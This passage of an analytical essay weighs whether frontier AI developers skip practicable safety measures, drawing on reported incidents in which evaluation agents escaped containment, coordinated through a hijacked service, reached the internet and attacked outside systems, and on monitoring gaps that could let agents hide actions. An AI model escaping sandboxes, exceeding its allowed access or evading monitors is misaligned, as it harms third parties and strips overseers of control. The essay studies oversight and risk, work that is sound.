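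OpenAI's July breach had a different immediate cause. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* calls it a containment failure because the models had to defeat controls, whereas Anthropic's models found the connection open. Checking the configuration more carefully might not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

The incidents do share a less obvious cause: some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic likewise warns that agents look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, and it now asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution. This is easy to check when a target is broken but harder when no model has yet solved the task, because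 the task may only be difficult. Removing every unsolved task would leave a test that can't detect a new level of ability.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

These incidents are poor evidence about the products customers use. Developers turn off some safeguards when they test for hacking ability, because if a model refuses the task, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got around its refusals. The tests also reward persistence, and companies run them thousands of times, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear.

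Later experiments support the distinction. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround a commercial product could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a separate safeguard for autonomous programming would have blocked two of them. Both companies were checking their own products against attacks they already knew about, so the results probably overstate how well these measures work.

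The incidents are stronger evidence about how companies use models internally. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index had criticised almost every company for neglecting the risks of internal use, and in these incidents the models did damage before or without any release. Tests and products also aren't completely separate, because Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards.

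### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Meanwhile it built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must now state in every prompt what the model may and may not touch, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents had done.

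The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a programme that began in early April, before the July incidents. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The programme is better evidence of what was practicable than a later repair, because it shows that Anthropic could redirect a large group of staff before public embarrassment forced it to. Anthropic says that it overlooked tests in this work, especially those run by outsiders.

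OpenAI first stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and wider monitoring. Automated systems now monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. If these systems detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

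### What a later repair can prove

American courts have long been wary of inferring that whatever a company did in the weeks after an incident, it could have done before. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Careful firms also improve things after accidents, and fewer would do so if each improvement were treated as an admission of fault. But a court may admit the repair as evidence that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

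Under the rule, a repair can show that a measure was possible, but not that the company should have foreseen the danger. A repair is also weak evidence that the cost was proportionate. A company that has just broken into someone else's servers may spend more on precautions than they are worth, to reassure regulators and customers. Anthropic says that some of its changes go further than the incidents might strictly require.

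Later fixes are imperfect evidence of what was available in the spring. Anthropic's engineers built their classifier in about a month, but by then they had transcripts of real escapes to learn from. A team working in the spring would have had to guess more of what to look for. Management is now more willing to delay research, but that doesn't make a measure more feasible, so its earlier unwillingness is no excuse for not acting then.

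Some of the measures were already in use before July, so the inference is unnecessary for them. OpenAI was monitoring internal programming agents and its most advanced training runs, though not every run in which models used tools. On 20 July, OpenAI also described an earlier internal model whose unwanted behaviour it had caught through monitoring. It had paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored access. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had been using its own models to look for weaknesses in its isolated test environments since it developed Mythos Preview, and the idea had also been published.

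Monitoring has an unusually clear cost, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. In an example with invented figures, a company spends $1 billion a year running models in training and tests where they can use tools. Monitoring all of it would cost $200 million. With the disproportion factor D at 1, monitoring would have to lower the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points to justify that cost. If hacking tests accounted for a twentieth of the computing, monitoring only those would cost $10 million and would have to lower the probability by 0.01 percentage points.

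Monitoring only the most dangerous tests could pay for much of itself by avoiding the cost of incidents. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That estimate excludes staff time, delayed research and the harm to Hugging Face. The case for monitoring these tests before July is therefore strong, though monitoring every run is more open to dispute.

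### What OpenAI knew before 8 July

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment that Kamin and Rachlinski published in 1995, three-quarters of the participants who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify further precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened said it was negligent not to have taken those precautions. OpenAI can reasonably ask to be protected from this bias, because its agents used previously unreported flaws and it describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking outsiders without authorisation.

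The best answer to the objection is a list of what people at OpenAI saw at the time, which the company's own report supplies:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and gaining internet access that OpenAI had disallowed.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue.
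- On 5 July, after the service had broken down, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the routes they had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different flaw.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

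By 5 July it was foreseeable that agents with the same tasks would look for another way out, even though nobody could have known which flaw they would use on 8 July. The sensible precaution was to keep the tests stopped until someone understood what had happened. Unlike the mine owner in Edwards, which had never considered supporting the road, OpenAI did investigate and repair the service. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board, which other staff had seen weeks earlier. Passing such reports upwards and waiting a few more days would have been a small burden.

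This chronology comes from OpenAI alone. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's response or its planned fixes. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored, so this part of OpenAI's account is fairly credible. Its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach is less credible, because OpenAI expanded that monitoring with this incident in mind.

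The companies also had some warning from outside. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in a report it published at about that time, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report makes it harder for any company to call misbehaving agents a complete surprise, though it wouldn't have led them to expect hundreds of agents working together.

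An open internet connection in a hacking test is an obvious danger, and Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented all four incidents. The behaviour of Mythos 5 was much harder to foresee. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would still have missed the incident because it also accepted that reasoning. It isn't clear that a better measure existed for this part of the problem.

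### Another escape in September

In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a route to the internet. But on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it had contained the incident.

If the August measures couldn't prevent an escape in September, adopting them in the spring might not have prevented the one in July. Δp in the inequality was therefore smaller than OpenAI's announcements suggested, though not necessarily close to zero, because by mid-August OpenAI had only started to put some of the controls in place and many workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. A precaution can also be worth taking if it only makes escapes rarer or helps someone notice them sooner.

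The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

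Outsiders have confirmed less than that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

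## What do insiders' warnings add?

People who work for a frontier developer see warning signs that outsiders learn of only after an accident, if at all. They may also know what a safeguard would cost, which critics usually have to guess. Since 2024, many current and former employees have spoken publicly about safety, and some chief executives have joined them. Together their statements can sound like a single accusation, but the speakers make three different claims:

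- A company left out a particular precaution that it could have taken.
- Nobody has an adequate way to control advanced AI.
- All companies should slow down together.

An insider's warning bears directly on whether a company does less than is practicable only if the insider claims that the company failed to take some safety measure. If a safety method doesn't exist, a company can't be neglecting it, and people who want every company to slow down together may think that no company could reasonably do so alone.

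### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

When the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Leike was accusing OpenAI of doing too little for safety, but in that sentence he named no precaution that an outsider could check.

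In June, former OpenAI employees warned in the "Right to Warn" open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke up about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Their complaint concerned the conditions for speaking out, so it matters mainly for judging how much we can infer from insiders' silence.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's technical staff in February, made a more specific claim. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reports that in September he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had left security flaws open for long periods. Employees could have used them to get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4, he said. Fixing access controls is ordinary security work, so he was accusing OpenAI of neglecting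 a problem with an obvious fix. He also said that nobody knows how to ensure that human-level AI will be safe. That claim is about the state of the science, and either claim could be true without the other.

His account provides little evidence about OpenAI's security today, but it has some later support. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

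### A letter with more than 1,100 signatures

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

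Employees at the biggest AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The employees were therefore asking only for the means to slow down jointly, which is less than the headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests.

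*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the idea and said that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". The employees' letter can't be much of an accusation against OpenAI if the company was happy to endorse it. The number of signatures shows that worry about the pace of development is common among people close to the technology, but the signatories didn't identify any safeguard that their employers had left out.

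### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 100 million views within days. On 5 October he repeated his warnings at a New York City Council hearing. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, and he called for slower development of frontier models.

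Coxon claimed both that no adequate method exists and that the industry should slow down. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The AI Safety Index's reviewers reached a similar conclusion about the lack of a plan from outside the company, and Hubinger is in a much better position to know. But his statement doesn't show that Anthropic has overlooked a plan that would work.

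Coxon's evidence of safety omissions is weaker than his language suggests. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he told the council AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later". But a month earlier he had said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He feared that competition would force companies to skip steps in future. Four months is a short time in which to notice neglect, but his testimony slightly favours Anthropic on its conduct so far.

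The size of Coxon's audience adds nothing to the evidence. Leike's post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" in a post that had about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread further partly because the public had turned against data centres, and partly because repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

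### Two employees who asked for better monitoring

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from September 2026, describes the most useful complaint, which two OpenAI employees made privately in emails to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security protocols.

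The claim is that OpenAI did not take a measure that was clearly available, since it was already monitoring some of its other systems. The claim also adds to OpenAI's published account of the weeks before the attack. The earliest warning in that account dates from late May, and these emails may be older. They suggest that executives had heard about the danger in general terms, even if nobody could have predicted how the agents would escape.

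The executives' reason for refusing also matters. Delay is a burden, but a release date alone doesn't show that the burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

One reason for caution is that the two employees are anonymous, though the newspaper saw the messages. It also isn't clear exactly what monitoring they wanted or whether it would have caught the agents. Large companies receive many warnings about problems that never occur, and reporters look for the ones that came true. OpenAI responded that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

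The emails and Saunders's testimony together are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI passed over some practicable precautions, but not that the industry as a whole did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a research nonprofit, called the problem "OpenAI-specific" in some sense, because the company seemed to have had "very bad security" and sloppy training practices. He added that other companies weren't much better, but that is a general impression that doesn't identify any precaution they missed.

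### Three researchers whom OpenAI fired

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

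Their warnings concern the written reasoning that many current models produce while working on a problem. Staff can check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some newer designs could let a model reason for longer but write less of it down. Balesni proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that keeping models open to monitoring needs "an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI".

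Balesni calls for joint restraint, but the proposal relies on a precaution that already exists, since a company can keep the kind of model it has. It is unclear how much capability a company would lose by doing so. It is also not established that OpenAI has abandoned the precaution. The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique that reveals less of the model's thinking, but OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused".

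Korbak's complaint was narrower. He had told colleagues he was worried that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack properly, and OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry. His complaint was about something OpenAI didn't do, although the company had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs.

### Why chief executives warn

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Both steps require others to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds five principles for legislation and says that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

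But Amodei also proposed a measure that any company could take alone. Outside evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for rivals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Anthropic later announced that METR's staff would get hardware, office space and access to internal systems. In November, Amodei wrote that the work had begun.

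If Anthropic could arrange for embedded evaluators in about two months, it could probably have done so earlier, and so could its rivals. The main drawback is probably the risk of leaks, which Anthropic limits by telling employees not to share model architectures with METR. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which is some evidence that such access is useful. Amodei's essay is therefore better evidence that embedded evaluators are a practicable safeguard than many of the employees' warnings are for any specific claim.

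Amodei's motives are open to question. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the documents it needs to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a marketing ploy before the share sale as one possible reading of the essay, though Alberto chooses to take Amodei at his word. A chief executive who warns that AI agents could soon take over the entire internet is also advertising how powerful the technology is. A coordinated slowdown might suit the companies already ahead, and Amodei says developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

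These motives give readers a reason to discount his predictions. They matter less for his admission that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic, since that is unlikely to impress investors. METR can confirm that evaluators can work inside a company, whatever his motives.

### What it costs to speak, and who does

Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be mistaken. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took much less risk, since some of their bosses had signed it. The researchers OpenAI fired may have lost a great deal, but they also have a grievance, which is a reason to look for documents that support their account.

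All these people chose to speak, so their views may not be typical. Researchers who join a safety team are probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, while anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to resign over it or write an open letter. People who consider the work too dangerous may never take a job at a frontier developer, which would bias the sample in the other direction. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at every company would remove much of this bias, and could include a question about which precautions managers had turned down.

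Most of the insiders' specific claims about omitted safety work concern OpenAI. Its rivals may take more care, or their employees may be less free to talk. In the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found no clear channel for raising concerns at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It advised them to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. It considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and was suppressing dissent in other ways.

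A written policy may not be enough to reassure staff. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, told the New York hearing that the company had strong protections against retaliation. Yet Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know those grounds may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

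The city council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines recovered from AI companies. This would compensate some people for the risk of speaking out, and an unfounded complaint would earn nothing. But companies can be fined only for breaking the law, and they can skip many practicable precautions without doing so.

### Those who reject the warnings

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, considers an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and President Donald Trump have gone further and dismissed the fears themselves, with Trump calling them a "hoax". Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train their models on, so Huang also has a commercial interest. Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even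 Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate".

The two OpenAI employees complained that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Their complaint doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence, so someone who sides with Zuckerberg about a slowdown, or regards extinction as far-fetched, can still think OpenAI should have listened to them.

At the hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer answered that she didn't know, and that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable. She added that OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that the model will stay under human control. This standard limits total risk, so it is stricter than reasonable practicability. If Coxon and Hubinger are right about how little anyone knows, OpenAI would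 struggle to meet that standard for much more capable models.

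## Are the risks too uncertain to support the finding?

At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know how likely the worst case was, and nobody else has a figure that most experts accept. This is a serious problem for the claim that frontier developers do less for safety than is practicable. The inequality drawn from the Edwards case compares a measure's cost with the harm it should prevent, and a measure can't remove more risk than exists.

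Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would rule out a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a yearly probability of one in 1,000, the safeguard is worth $1 billion a year, ten times its cost. If the probability is one in a billion, the safeguard is worth $1,000 a year. These figures are invented, but a critic of the industry faces the same problem with real ones. The critic has to prove the accusation, and can't show that the cost is proportionate without being able to tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in a billion.

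### Forecasts that differ a hundredfold

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why estimates of this kind are so poor. An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which records it uses. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a very large asteroid impact, which nobody has directly observed, by extrapolating from data on thousands of small ones. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have no comparable record and no reliable theory, so they have to rely on personal judgment.

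Those judgments vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in methods that have improved predictions in fields such as geopolitics. The table gives their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

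| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest figure in the table is at least 100 times the lowest. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds after months of argument.

Past accuracy can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below a floor of 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event the same probability as a one-in-a-hundred event. If the events range evenly from impossible to certain, her floor affects only about 1% of her forecasts and lowers her average score by a tiny amount. With ε as the floor, the number of forecasts needed to detect the difference under a common scoring rule is roughly

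1 ÷ ε⁴

If ε is 0.01, that is 100 million forecasts. People could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without damaging their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because worry about AI draws people into AI safety and forecasting.

This argument doesn't show that the risk is small. A forecaster who says one in a million has no better record with such events than one who says 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also direct their argument at governments, which they think shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on numbers that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. A developer doesn't need the public justification for filtering its own product that a government would need for a licensing law. But it still needs some reason to think the filter is worthwhile, and its guess about the probability of a catastrophe is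 no better founded than a government's.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where "normal" does not mean trivial. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity and calls existential threats a valid worry. But he sees many bottlenecks between more capable AI and its effects on the world, and expects those effects to take decades.

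Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. The two researchers call this risk "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. If catastrophic misalignment is like that, companies could be spending heavily to prevent something that was never going to happen.

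They take misuse more seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Against biological attacks, for instance, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

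Their recent statements allow more for the possibility that AI will develop abnormally fast. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that automates AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a nonprofit that will study that possibility, among other things. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. Someone could hold all these views and still think a particular company should have installed better filters.

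### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment on uplift gives some direct evidence about the risk from biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

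Of the 153 participants, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers gave everyone safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but didn't teach them laboratory methods or tell them which materials to use.

The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

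Participants with AI did make more partial progress. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

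The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is weaker evidence about newer models, which may make fewer such mistakes. It didn't test people who already have laboratory training, and it has no bearing on cyberattacks or loss of control.

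### Dangers that companies have declared

The developers have since said that some newer models have dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, one of its thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. These findings don't contradict the trial, because both models are about a year newer than the ones the novices used.

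Thresholds like these partly substitute for probabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A company that declares a threshold crossed has accepted that the model needs stronger protection, so it can't consistently claim that the danger is too speculative to justify spending anything on it.

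A threshold still doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, which also depends on how many people would try to cause one, what else they would need, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. Companies also rely on tests that may exaggerate how much a model can do for a real user. Hong and colleagues began their trial because models were scoring well on biology tests, but no one knew whether the models helped people in a laboratory. The researchers found much less benefit than those scores might suggest.

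A declaration may also advertise how powerful a model is, but it commits the company to extra safeguards, which discourages empty boasts. A company can avoid making one by keeping its thresholds vague or leaving them out, as xAI did when it finalised its framework. Such a company's silence should not be treated as evidence that its models are safer.

### Caution when the odds are unknown

*Radical Optionality* says that delay "carries its own risks", and safety regulators don't always wait for a reliable probability before acting. HSE, for example, says in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its account of how it makes decisions, that it takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur but too much uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence.

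The case for precaution is strongest for cyberattacks, since frontier models have already broken into outside companies' systems. The evidence on biological weapons is a declared threshold and mixed results from a trial of older models. The evidence on catastrophic loss of control is mostly theoretical argument and some worrying behaviour in tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that precaution needs a stronger justification than responding to proven harm does. They are especially wary of measures that burden people who aren't responsible for the harm or that bypass normal government. A developer that takes precautions with its own model does little of either, although filters can inconvenience innocent customers. Narayanan and Kapoor place proposed voluntary commitments to test models before release relatively low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

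But precaution gives a company little guidance on when it has done enough. Britain's nuclear regulator also uses numerical limits to decide this. Koessler and colleagues explain that it treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A developer can't tell whether it meets limits like these without an estimate of the risk.

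Caution may also be a reason both for and against the same safety measure. Making a model refuse cybersecurity work may seem careful, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it could take a useful tool away from defenders while determined attackers train their own models. Someone who is unsure whether refusals would hinder attackers more than defenders can't settle the matter by deciding to be careful.

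### Copying a rival without an estimate

Many of the shortfalls described so far don't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. Google DeepMind says it already uses several layers of safeguards, so it must think preventing misuse is worth some expense. If a rival's filters resist attacks much better at a similar cost, doubt about the danger is a poor reason to keep the weaker ones. Better filters also seem to need little extra computing, since Anthropic puts the overhead of its newer classifiers at about 1%.

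This reply assumes that the rival had good reasons for adopting the measure. HSE makes the same assumption about recognised good practice, but frontier AI may be too new for that assumption to hold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and warns that some emerging practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. A company might copy an expensive but ineffective practice that its rival adopted to impress regulators.

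Medical devices show how easily this can happen. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, manufacturers can now cite "state of the art" measures as evidence that they have reduced risks as far as possible, and this is part of a lack of rigour because it lets a firm avoid explaining why it did not reduce the risks further.

The argument for copying a rival's safety measure is therefore strongest when someone has tested whether the measure works. FAR.AI tested filters by running the same attacks against four companies' models. Nobody has tested whether risk committees work, so the case for copying them depends more on their low cost.

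Ziosi and colleagues also separate problems on which experts lack a consensus from failures to do what experts already agree on. Uncertainty is a fair excuse for problems of the first kind, such as not knowing how to control a system more capable than people, but not for failures such as leaving a hacking test connected to the internet.

### How much must a measure achieve?

Critics can also work backwards from the cost, as in the earlier examples of classifiers and monitoring. Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even point, the smallest reduction in yearly probability that would justify the money:

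break-even Δp = C ÷ (D × H)

The table applies this to three measures, with D at 1. All the costs and harms are illustrative.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (a risk office) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| $100 million (a major safeguard) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $3 billion (an SL5 facility) | 3 in 10 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

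A measure that costs $100 million a year is worth the money against a harm of $10 trillion if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by only one in 100,000. If the harm is $10 billion, the measure has to lower the probability by one in 100. That is demanding, because the measure would have to prevent such a disaster about once a century.

Forecasts of extinction give a rough idea of whether the smaller reduction is plausible. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about one in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' median of 3% is about one in 2,600. If extinction is counted as a $10 trillion loss, the $100 million safeguard would have to remove about a fifth of the risk the superforecasters estimate to be worth its price, but less than a thirtieth of the risk the experts estimate. Extinction would surely be worse than that, so the safeguard could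 probably remove less risk and still be worth the money. But for someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, no safeguard would be worth $100 million.

Break-even analysis therefore shows which decisions the disagreement among forecasters affects, though it doesn't resolve that disagreement. The risk office would have to reduce risk by so little to break even that people with very different views could approve it. The SL5 facility breaks even only on fairly pessimistic assumptions.

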